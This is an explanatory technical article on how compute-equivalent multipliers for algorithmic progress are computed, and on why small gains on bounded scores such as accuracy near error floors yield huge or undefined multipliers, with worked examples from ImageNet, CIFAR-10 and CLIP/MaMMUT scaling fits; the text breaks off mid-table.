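# Compute-equivalent multipliers for scores with a maximum: accuracy, win rates and protein-structure scores near their ceilings

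## Compute-equivalent multipliers and scores with a maximum

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more hardware or longer training. Methods have no natural unit, so researchers usually express this improvement in terms of compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a system (training compute) or to run it (inference compute). A new method's compute-equivalent multiplier is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new method's score. If the old method would need ten times as much, the multiplier is 10.

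Compute-equivalent multipliers work well for some scores and badly for others. Many common scores have a maximum, such as 100% for a classifier's accuracy or a game-playing program's win rate. As the old method nears the maximum, extra compute raises its score less and less, so a one-point gain there can convert into a multiplier of thousands, or into no finite number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems approach the maximum on most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) within a few years of their release, and on some within months. This also matters beyond benchmarks, because researchers use multipliers to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from ideas and how much from spending on hardware.

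### Why compute goes on a logarithmic axis

In a neural network, a forward pass computes the output for one training example, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the network. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) therefore calculate training compute as three times the operations in a forward pass, times the number of examples, times the number of passes through the data (epochs). When a paper doesn't report the details needed for this calculation, they multiply training time by the hardware's peak speed and a utilisation rate, often 0.3, because chips rarely run at peak speed.

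Erdil and Besiroglu give a training total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. On a linear axis one metre long, running from zero to 10²⁶, AlexNet would sit about five billionths of a metre from the left. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, so AlexNet and a 10²⁶ run would be a little over eight of those widths apart.

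A second reason to use a logarithmic axis is that equal distances on it represent equal ratios. A multiplier is a ratio, so it appears on the graph as a horizontal gap.

### Reading a multiplier off the graph

Plot the old method's score against the compute it receives and the result is the reference curve. To find the multiplier, take the score that the new method achieved, find the point where the reference curve reaches the same score, and read off the compute there. Then divide by the compute that the new method used:

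*m* = *C*(old) / *C*(new), where the old method with compute *C*(old) scores the same as the new method with compute *C*(new).

Suppose the old method's accuracy runs as follows.

| Training compute (operations) | Old method's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 40% |
| 10²⁰ | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 60% |
| 10²² | 70% |

A new method uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations and scores 60%. The old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach 60%, which is 5 times as much compute. With the new method's compute, the old one would have scored about 53%, so a seven-point gain here corresponds to a factor of 5. The same conversion holds throughout the table because the old method's curve is a straight line on the logarithmic axis, rising ten points for each tenfold increase in compute. The line can't stay straight forever, because at that rate the old method would score 100% at 10²⁵ operations and 110% at 10²⁶.

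Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *LeRoPE* to test a change to how language models encode word positions. They trained models of five sizes with the standard encoding and with their own, joined the points to make a curve for each encoding, and found the compute at which the standard curve reached the new encoding's result. At the largest size, the standard encoding needs 3.4% more compute to match the new one, a multiplier of 1.034. Their score is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, but the multiplier is calculated the same way.

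Their model sizes lay a factor of ten or more apart in compute, so the multiplier depends on how the curve is interpolated between them. If the new method in the example above had scored 65%, it would have fallen halfway between 10²¹ and 10²². On a logarithmic axis, the halfway point is 3.2 × 10²¹, which gives a multiplier of 16. On an ordinary axis, it is 5.5 × 10²¹, which gives about 28. Karypis and colleagues interpolate in the logarithm because straight lines on an ordinary axis overstate the multiplier for a loss curve of the usual shape. Using the logarithm reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

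Both Karypis and colleagues and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of training procedures, extend the line past the last measured point using the slope of its nearest segment. This is reasonable over a short distance, but it is a bad idea for a bounded score near its maximum, because the whole multiplier may then depend on a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

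Sometimes researchers have only a few published models and no curve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a fallback for these cases, which is to find a smaller model with the improvement that outscores a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the multiplier.

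*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies frequently discover multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. A multiplier in the thousands from a single new method is therefore worth checking, though its size alone doesn't make it wrong.

A multiplier also depends on where along the curve it is measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an undemanding loss target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, and the multiplier as the value of that function at one point. A single multiplier fully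 describes a pair of methods only if their curves run parallel on the logarithmic axis. Gundlach and colleagues also leave the function undefined when one method levels off before reaching the target performance.

### The 44-fold fall on ImageNet

The best-known early measurement of this kind comes from image classification. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. An annual competition that began in 2010 used a subset of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of test images for which a system's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the fraction for which any of its top five guesses matches.

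Top-5 scoring allows the extra guesses because each image has only one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A system that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. AlexNet won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, or 83.6% accuracy. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification track (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

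In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) fixed the score and measured the compute needed to reach it. They retrained AlexNet and a series of later architectures to 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their version of AlexNet reached. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. AlexNet therefore needed 69.3 billion operations for each image in the training set and EfficientNet-b0 needed 1.56 billion, a ratio of 44. (The compute for the backward pass and the number of images cancel.) Over seven years, the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware efficiency, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

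Hernandez and Brown asked how little compute the new methods needed to reach the old score. The multiplier in the worked example instead measures how much compute the old method would need to reach the new score. The two multipliers agree when the curves are parallel. But Hernandez and Brown's version requires only training runs that people can carry out, while the other may require a run that nobody could afford, or one that would never reach the new score.

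They thought 44 might be a serious underestimate of progress in image classification, because a count that starts from AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own advance to a level no earlier system had reached. But estimating how far an old system would have to be scaled up to match a new capability can produce an astronomical number without much meaning. In such cases, they recommended studying the whole curve instead.

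The figure of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the calculation would have given 30. The last 0.3 percentage points therefore account for almost a third of the headline figure. AlexNet's learning curve had flattened at about 79%, more than 20 points below the maximum score, and a flat reference curve inflates a multiplier wherever on the scale it occurs.

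Later estimates show faster progress. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers and found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. They also criticised measuring progress at a fixed score, because an easy target makes algorithms look less important and a hard one makes them look responsible for nearly all the progress. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. This estimate also has a wide interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses it as one of its inputs.

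### From a multiplier to a share of progress

Once a multiplier is in hand, it is tempting to ask what fraction of total progress the algorithms deserve. The usual route goes through effective compute, which is actual compute times the multiplier. If compute grew by a factor *g* over some period and better methods were worth a factor *m* over the same period, effective compute grew by *m* × *g*. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, and a sum has fractions:

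algorithmic share = ln *m* / (ln *m* + ln *g*)

Any base of logarithm gives the same result. Here is the share when compute has grown a thousandfold.

| Multiplier *m* | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% |

An inflated multiplier therefore inflates the share attributed to algorithms. Taking the logarithm reduces the error but can still leave it large. If a true multiplier of 3 is estimated as a million because the reference curve went flat, algorithms go from a minor contributor to the main one, even though the methods are the same. A multiplier with no finite value pushes the share to 100%.

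In real cases, the formula yields a moderate share for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet by 2018, for a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The algorithmic share of that rise is 20%. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold and compute growth of seven orders of magnitude, which makes the algorithmic share 38%.

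The formula assumes that a tenfold gain from methods is interchangeable with a tenfold gain from hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that this requires algorithmic progress to be scale-free, meaning that it affects capability only through the product of the two factors. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that this condition fails for at least one very important innovation. Some of the gain attributed to the transformer under the formula would not have appeared if compute had stayed at its old level.

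The formula also has no term for data. A multiplier measured across real systems tends to include the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, better data may account for most of the gain. Published estimates of yearly progress cited in the same essay range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. These inputs are too uncertain to support an algorithmic share quoted to the nearest percentage point.

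### Bounded scores and rating points

A bounded metric is a score that cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Accuracy is the most familiar example, and win rate is another. Protein-structure prediction uses two more: GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of a predicted protein backbone lies close to the experimental structure, and lDDT, which measures how well a prediction preserves the local distances between atoms. On all of these metrics, gains of the same size can differ in difficulty. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five points, but the first cuts the errors in every 10,000 answers from 501 to 1, while the second cuts them from 1,100 to 600.

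Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, have no maximum. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured game-playing agents on boards of several sizes and found that, through the main part of their improvement, each tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points. At that rate, a 100-point gain corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.6, wherever in that range the agent starts. Ratings stopped rising once the agents played perfectly, a limit set by the game rather than the rating scale.

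## Why a small gain near the ceiling becomes a large multiplier

In the board-game experiments, each extra Elo point required roughly the same increase in compute. The increase needed for an extra point of accuracy, however, depends on how many errors are left, because of the usual shape of an error curve.

### From an error curve to a multiplier

Let *e* be the error rate, the fraction of answers a system gets wrong. For many neural networks, error falls with compute roughly as

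*e*(*C*) = *f* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is training compute. The error floor, *f*, is the error rate that remains however much compute the method gets. The scaling exponent, *b*, sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows, and *a* sets its scale. With *b* = 0.25, multiplying compute by ten divides the error above the floor by about 1.8.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found this shape in the ImageNet error of transformer image classifiers. The error followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models had higher error than that line predicts. Extrapolating from them suggests that even a model of infinite capacity would make some mistakes.

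A floor can come from the task or from the method. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for task floors. If the right output depends on information missing from the input, no model, however large, can recover it, because processing can't create information. Creative writing has a floor of this kind, but arithmetic doesn't. A method can also have a higher floor than its task, for example because its training set is fixed. A later method can get below that higher floor, but not below the task's.

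Now suppose that the old method, with compute *C*, has error *e*₀, and that a new method with the same compute has the lower error *e*₁. Rearranging the curve gives the compute the old method needs for any error *e* above its floor:

*C*(*e*) = (*a* / (*e* − *f*))^(1/*b*)

Dividing the compute for *e*₁ by the compute for *e*₀ cancels *a* and leaves the multiplier:

*m* = ((*e*₀ − *f*) / (*e*₁ − *f*))^(1/*b*)

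The formula for the multiplier raises the ratio of the two errors, both measured from the floor, to the power 1/*b*. Since *b* is usually well below 1, this power is large. For example, it is 4 when *b* is 0.25.

Taking the logarithm of *C*(*e*) and differentiating gives the cost of the next small improvement:

d ln *C* / d*e* = −1 / (*b*(*e* − *f*))

The minus sign means that compute rises as error falls. The left-hand side is the proportional increase in compute per unit of error, and the distance to the floor is in the denominator on the right. Halving that distance therefore doubles the proportional increase in compute needed for the next small gain. As *e* approaches *f*, both this increase and the total compute grow without limit, so the old method never reaches its floor with a finite amount of compute.

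### The same one-point gain at different heights

The table below applies the formula to one-point gains, with a floor of zero. The second exponent, 0.154, is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for ImageNet classifiers.

| Error before | Error after | Multiplier, *b* = 0.25 | Multiplier, *b* = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 9% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 5% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 90 |
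| 1% | 0% | no finite value | no finite value |

Each row is one point of accuracy. The first removes a thirtieth of the errors and the fourth removes half of them.

The large multipliers at low error aren't artefacts in themselves. If a new method is exactly twice as efficient as the old one at every level of compute, with the same error floor of zero and *b* = 0.25, it cuts the error by 16% wherever it starts: from 30% to 25.2%, from 10% to 8.4%, or from 2% to 1.7%. Its gain shrinks from almost five points to about a third of a point, while its multiplier stays at 2. Gaining a full point is much harder at 2% error than at 30%, and if the curve is right, a multiplier of 16 is a fair measure of how much harder.

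The multiplier is very sensitive to *b* and *f*, and both are hard to determine. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected published ImageNet results and estimated that compute grew as the ninth power of performance, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.11. Halving the error would then take 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. Their 95% confidence interval for the power is 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for their exponent, 0.075 to 0.229, gives a range from about 20 to about 10,000 times.

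The form of the curve is also uncertain. Thompson and colleagues projected the compute needed to reduce ImageNet error from 11.5%, the best result at the time, which by their estimate had taken about 10²³ operations. Under a power law, reaching 5% error would take 10²⁸ operations and reaching 1% would take 10³⁷. Under an exponential curve that fitted the past data about equally well, the same targets would take 10³⁶ and 10¹²⁹. Past results therefore do little to constrain the curve near the ceiling. The projections date from 2020 and assume that methods improve only as they had before.

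The floor matters just as much. Here is the step from 2% to 1% error again, with *b* fixed at 0.25.

| Old method's floor | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 81 |
| 0.8% | 1,296 |
| 0.9% | 14,641 |
| 1% | no finite value |

The observed scores are the same in every row, but raising the assumed floor from 0.8% to 0.9% makes the multiplier 11 times as large.

### Measured costs on a small image test

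CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, small enough that researchers can train on it thousands of times. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, developed separate training procedures for three accuracy targets. Reaching 94% took 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, 95% took 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and 96% took 7.2 × 10¹⁵. The first extra point multiplied the compute by 3.9 and the second by 5.1. With an error floor of zero, these results imply a *b* of about 0.14. However, Jordan widened the network for each higher target and also changed its design and the data processing for the 96% version, so the results don't trace a single method's curve.

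Another of Jordan's experiments does hold the method fixed. Image classifiers are usually trained with each picture mirrored at random, so a picture may appear the same way round several times in a row. Jordan alternated the mirroring instead. He compared the two schemes at four training lengths, with 400 runs for each combination, and estimated how much longer training with random mirroring would have to run to match the alternating version.

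| Passes through the data | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, alternating | Gain in points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.10% | 93.28% | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 93.74% | 93.87% | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 94.01% | 94.07% | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| 80 | 94.12% | 94.16% | 0.05 | 2.02 |

The gain in points falls to about a quarter of its starting value while the multiplier rises from 1.15 to 2.02, because the random-mirroring curve in the second column is flattening. Successive doublings of training time add 0.65, 0.27 and 0.10 points, so the curve is levelling off a little above 94%, nearly six points short of a perfect score. As with AlexNet's flattened learning curve, the multiplier grows even though the score is still well below its nominal maximum.

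The last row also depends on a very small gain, 0.046 points before rounding, and each average has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.014 points. Jordan repeated the comparison, averaging each prediction over several shifted and mirrored copies of the test image. The gain after 80 passes was then only 0.017 points, and the multiplier was 1.32, slightly below its value at 40 passes. The multiplier clearly rises in general, but its final value of 2 is uncertain.

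The speed-up from other training methods also depends on the target. *Drop-Muon* (2025), which saves time by updating only some of a network's layers at each step, reports a notable speed-up on CIFAR-10 when the target is 90% accuracy on the training images, but little or none at targets of 60%, 70% and 80%.

### Noise grows along with the multiplier

The marginal-cost formula applies to measurement error as well as to real gains. Suppose a test has 10,000 independent questions, the floor is zero and *b* is 0.25. At a true error rate of 30%, the standard error is about 0.46 points, equivalent to a difference of about 6% in compute. At a true error rate of 1%, the standard error is only 0.1 points, but it is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in compute, so the multiplier is less precise even though the score is more precise. With 1,000 questions and the same 1% error rate, the factor is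 about 3.5.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores are near the highest level observed and the top systems are no longer statistically distinguishable. On a saturated benchmark, the difference between first and second place may be due to chance alone, but the formula still converts it into a multiplier.

Fixing a target score doesn't remove this problem. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an automated search cut the time that Jordan's 96% procedure needed from 26.4 seconds to 25.1. One candidate was that fast but missed the target, averaging 95.956%. The winning version averaged 96.008%. By the slope of Jordan's three results, that 0.052-point gap corresponds to about 10% of compute, roughly twice what the search saved.

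### A threshold test on ImageNet

To support their criticism of fixed-score measurement, Erdil and Besiroglu used their statistical model to estimate how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed to reach each of five top-1 accuracies. The last column converts these halving times into yearly multipliers.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
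| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the spread as an order of magnitude, which is right for halving times, but the yearly multipliers differ by a factor of more than 80,000. Most of that difference arises between 84% and 88% because of the model's structure.

The model uses the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy *P* is the product of two such curves, one for compute and one for data, with random noise *ε* added on the logit scale:

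σ⁻¹(*P*) = σ⁻¹(σ(*K*) × σ(*D*)) + *ε*

*K* = 0.889 + 0.159*t* + 0.154 ln(compute)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019*t* + 0.063 ln(data)

*K* and *D* are effective compute and effective data, and *t* is the number of years since 2012. Compute and data are measured in multiples of what AlexNet used. The terms in *t* represent algorithmic progress, which can make better use of compute, data or both. When effective compute is large, the gap between the compute curve and 1 is close to a power law with exponent 0.154, which is the source of the figure in the earlier table.

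Both factors are below 1, so their product is lower than either. For a training set the size of ImageNet in 2012, the logarithm of data is zero, and the data factor is σ(1.783), or about 0.86. However much compute is used, predicted accuracy can't exceed about 86%, so the error curve has a floor of about 14%. Erdil and Besiroglu don't state this cap, but it follows from their coefficients. A hundred times as many images would raise the cap only to about 89%.

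Under these coefficients, a 2012 method would need about 50 times AlexNet's compute to reach 70% accuracy, about 100,000 times to reach 80% and about 300 billion times to reach 85%, and no amount of compute would get it to 86%.

The cap also accounts for the halving times. Write *s* for the data factor in a given year. Holding accuracy at *P* and differentiating the model with respect to time gives the yearly fall in the logarithm of the compute required:

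(0.159 + 0.019 *s*(1 − *s*) / (*s* − *P*)) / 0.154

The denominator *s* − *P* is the distance between the target and the cap, the same quantity as *e* − *f* in the first derivation. For 2017, with ImageNet-sized data, the formula gives halving times of 7.66, 7.44, 6.69 and 5.36 months for the first four targets, all within a tenth of a month of the published values. At 88%, it gives no answer, because the cap was about 86.7% in 2017 and doesn't reach 88% until about the start of 2023. The formula gives a halving time of 0.67 months only when the cap is about a tenth of a point above the target.

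This reconstruction is an inference, since Erdil and Besiroglu don't say which year or data size they used for their table. If it is right, the multiplier of 250,000 describes a target that has only just become reachable in the model. The compute required to reach it is falling from infinity, so for a short time it can fall at almost any rate. For comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu put the accuracy of the top models trained without extra data at about 87%.

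The whole difference between targets also depends on one coefficient, 0.019, which represents better use of data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If its true value is zero, every target below the cap has the same halving time, about 8.1 months, and the same yearly multiplier, about 2.8. If it is negative, progress looks slower at high targets than at low ones. The test is therefore good evidence that a target near a cap can produce an enormous multiplier, but it does little to show that ImageNet methods ever improved at such a rate.

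### One score level or a whole field

A multiplier near the ceiling may mean only that the old method would need *m* times as much compute to reach the same score. It may instead mean that researchers across the field can now do with a given budget what used to take *m* times as much compute, whatever their goal. The broader claim can be badly wrong even when the claim about the one score is true.

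Two hypothetical methods differ only in their error floors, 1% for the old and 0.5% for the new, with *b* = 0.25 for both. On a small budget, the old method's error is 30% and the new one's is 29.5%, so the multiplier is 1.07. On a larger budget, the errors are 2% and 1.5%, and the multiplier is 16. When the errors are 1.6% and 1.1%, it is 1,296. Once the new method's error reaches 1%, the multiplier has no finite value. Each multiplier is correct at its own score level, but none is the new method's overall efficiency gain, because the two curves aren't parallel. A forecaster who put 1,296 into the formula for effective compute would greatly overstate what the new method does for anyone working at 30% error.

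Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference method can have a similar effect without any ceiling. They considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The series' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the older LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

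There is still a good case for taking some very large multipliers seriously. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than a point but cuts failures by a factor of ten. With a floor of zero and *b* = 0.25, the old method would need 10,000 times the compute to match it. If a job takes 100 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, 99% reliability per step gives a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake, while 99.9% gives 90%. Real errors aren't independent, and Majumdar shows that how they accumulate varies with how strongly distant parts of an output depend on one another. Intermittent checks that correct mistakes also reduce the damage. But someone who needs the longer job done has little use for the 99% system, so for them the multiplier of 10,000 reflects a real difference in what the two methods can do.

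Comparing two real systems directly gives a firmer multiplier than reading one from the flat end of a curve, though often a much smaller one. The best CIFAR-10 system of 2011 used 26 times as much compute to reach 80.5% as Jordan's procedure later used to reach 94%. The 2011 method would therefore need more than 26 times the compute to match Jordan's result, and this bound doesn't depend on a guess about where the older method's curve levels off. Ho and colleagues made similar comparisons between recent language models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues also measured progress as the rise in capability on a fixed training budget, which stays finite even when the old method could never have reached the new score.

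## Where the attainable ceiling lies

Near the top of a scale, the multiplier depends heavily on the score at which the old method's curve levels off. This score is easy to confuse with two other limits.

The nominal ceiling is the highest score the metric's definition allows, such as 100% accuracy on ImageNet. The attainable ceiling is the highest score any system could reach on the actual test. If 4% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 96%. Ambiguous questions and experimental errors in reference protein structures also lower the attainable ceiling.

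An error floor is specific to one method. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained speech recognisers of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. A network with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving at about 170 hours, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. The task therefore still had room for improvement when the smaller network levelled off.

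Only the old method's floor goes into the multiplier formula. Finding errors in a test therefore gives only a minimum for *f*, and the true value may be much higher. Rosenfeld (2021) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* with a test that had no errors. He trained a "teacher" network on one part of CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the rest, and trained "student" networks on the relabelled images. The teacher's answers were correct by definition, and the four largest students were big enough to reproduce them, so their lowest possible error was zero. Yet the error levelled off even before the students reached the teacher's size.

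### Estimating a floor from a curve

Suppose the old method's error is 12%, then 8%, then 6%, with ten times as much compute at each step. If the curve is a power law with a floor, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same factor each time:

(12 − *f*) / (8 − *f*) = (8 − *f*) / (6 − *f*)

The solution is *f* = 4%. The distances are 8, 4 and 2 points, so each tenfold increase in compute halves the error above the floor. For any three errors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ at equal compute ratios, the floor is

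*f* = (*e*₁*e*₃ − *e*₂²) / (*e*₁ + *e*₃ − 2*e*₂)

Researchers normally fit a curve to many more data points, but the estimate still depends on how much the improvement slows, and a small measurement error can change it a lot. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error at a 6% error rate is 0.75 percentage points. If the last measurement had been 6.75%, the estimated floor would be 6.2%. If it had been 5.25%, the formula would give a negative number, meaning the data points show no sign of a floor.

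Hestness and colleagues described a learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a model performs no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law until it reaches an irreducible level. They attributed this level to mislabelled examples and to mistakes that no system could avoid with the information it has. They reached it only on toy problems, never on a real application. They also plotted error against training data rather than compute.

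"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" found error floors for translation models of fixed size. Each model's error followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.30 for the larger. When the best model size was chosen for each amount of data, the exponent was only 0.128. Halving the error above the floor takes about 7 times as much data with an exponent of 0.36, and over 200 times as much with 0.128. A reference curve for "the old method" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether the model can grow.

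*Scaling Vision Transformers* applied a similar law to compute. The study covered models from five million to two billion parameters and training sets from one million to three billion images. Its law includes a floor, written *c*, and also adds a constant *d* to compute, to describe the other end of the curve:

*E* = *a*(*C* + *d*)^(−*b*) + *c*

The constant *d* stops the predicted error from growing without limit as compute approaches zero, since even a model that always guesses the most common class gets some answers right. The study took the error floor as evidence for a fundamental performance ceiling on ImageNet. But in some of its other results, the floor came from the size of the training set. One model's error never fell below 27% with 30 million training images, but reached 19% with more.

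### Fitted floors for two language-vision methods

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of law to two methods: CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. They trained both in 15 configurations, on between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion image-caption pairs. They then tested the models on ImageNet, without training on its labels, and on retrieval from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A retrieval counts as an error if the right match isn't among the top five results.

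The law with a floor, when fitted to the smaller runs, predicted the larger ones better than a pure power law did. This is good evidence that the curves bend, but it doesn't show where they level off.

The main fits used a cosine schedule, which gradually shrinks the training adjustments. Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the work with a constant schedule, which trains less well but cut the study's compute by 98%. The fitted floors are as follows.

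| Test | Method | Floor, cosine schedule | Floor, constant schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | MaMMUT | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| MS-COCO retrieval | CLIP | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| MS-COCO retrieval | MaMMUT | 21.2% | 24.9% |

Whether MaMMUT has the lower or higher floor on ImageNet depends on which of the two schedules is used. CLIP's retrieval floor is almost 13 points lower under the worse schedule. A worse schedule is unlikely to improve a method's limit that much, so most of this difference is probably extrapolation error.

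None of the floors in the table marks the best score attainable on the test. A model in *Scaling Vision Transformers* had already reached 9.55% error on ImageNet, below CLIP's fitted floor of 11.1%. That model had trained on ImageNet's labels and CLIP hadn't, so the two methods have different limits.

The cosine coefficients also give a multiplier that grows with compute until it is undefined. Below roughly 10²⁰ operations, CLIP does better than MaMMUT, so MaMMUT's multiplier is less than 1. At 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, the predicted errors are 20.4% for CLIP and 18.4% for MaMMUT, and CLIP would need about 2.9 times the compute to match MaMMUT. At 2.1 × 10²² operations, the multiplier is about 20. At about 2.5 × 10²³, MaMMUT's predicted error is 11.1%, and the multiplier is undefined because CLIP's fitted curve never gets that low.

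The constant-schedule coefficients give the opposite outcome at large scale. MaMMUT levels off at 19.8%, CLIP overtakes it again at about 8 × 10²¹ operations, and eventually CLIP reaches a level that MaMMUT can't match with any amount of compute. Both outcomes lie outside the measured range. Nezhurina and colleagues' conclusion that MaMMUT improves faster with scale is much safer within that range.

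They also compared two predictions with larger training runs. For CLIP, they predicted 79.6% accuracy and measured 79.2%. For MaMMUT, they predicted 82.0% and measured 80.3%, a shortfall they attribute to showing the model the same images about nine times. On the fitted curve, that 1.7-point difference is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 in compute.

### The floor and sampling noise together

Suppose a new method cuts the error from 6% to 5%, and *b* is 0.25. The second column of this table gives the multiplier for several assumed floors. The last two columns give it if the new method's true error is one standard error higher or lower than measured. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points.

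| Assumed floor | Multiplier at 5% error | At 5.69% error | At 4.31% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 4% | 16 | 2.0 | about 1,700 |
| 4.5% | 81 | 2.5 | no finite value |
| 4.9% | about 14,600 | 3.8 | no finite value |
| 5% | no finite value | 4.4 | no finite value |

All three multipliers are modest without a floor, but with a floor of 4%, ordinary sampling error can change a multiplier of 16 to 2 or 1,700. A decrease of two standard errors would put the new method's error below the floor, so a conventional 95% interval for the multiplier has no upper limit.

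The marginal-cost formula gives a quick estimate of this sensitivity. One standard error changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.7 with no floor and about 16 with a floor of 4%. The second estimate is rough because the curve bends sharply so close to the floor. In the table, the factor is about 8 in one direction and over 100 in the other.

A longer test helps, but the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the floor. By the same approximation, keeping one standard error within a factor of 2 takes about 630 questions with no floor and about 16,000 with a floor of 4%. These figures also treat the old method's score as exact. Some of the noise cancels if both methods answer the same questions, but uncertainty about the floor remains.

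### Errors in the tests

If fitted floors are this unreliable, it makes sense to look for errors in the test directly. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) provided new labels, known as ReaL, for ImageNet's test images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* compares several systems on both the original and the ReaL labels.

| System | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | 87.54% | 90.54% |
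| ViT-H/14 | 88.55% | 90.72% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 91.02% |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 90.81% |

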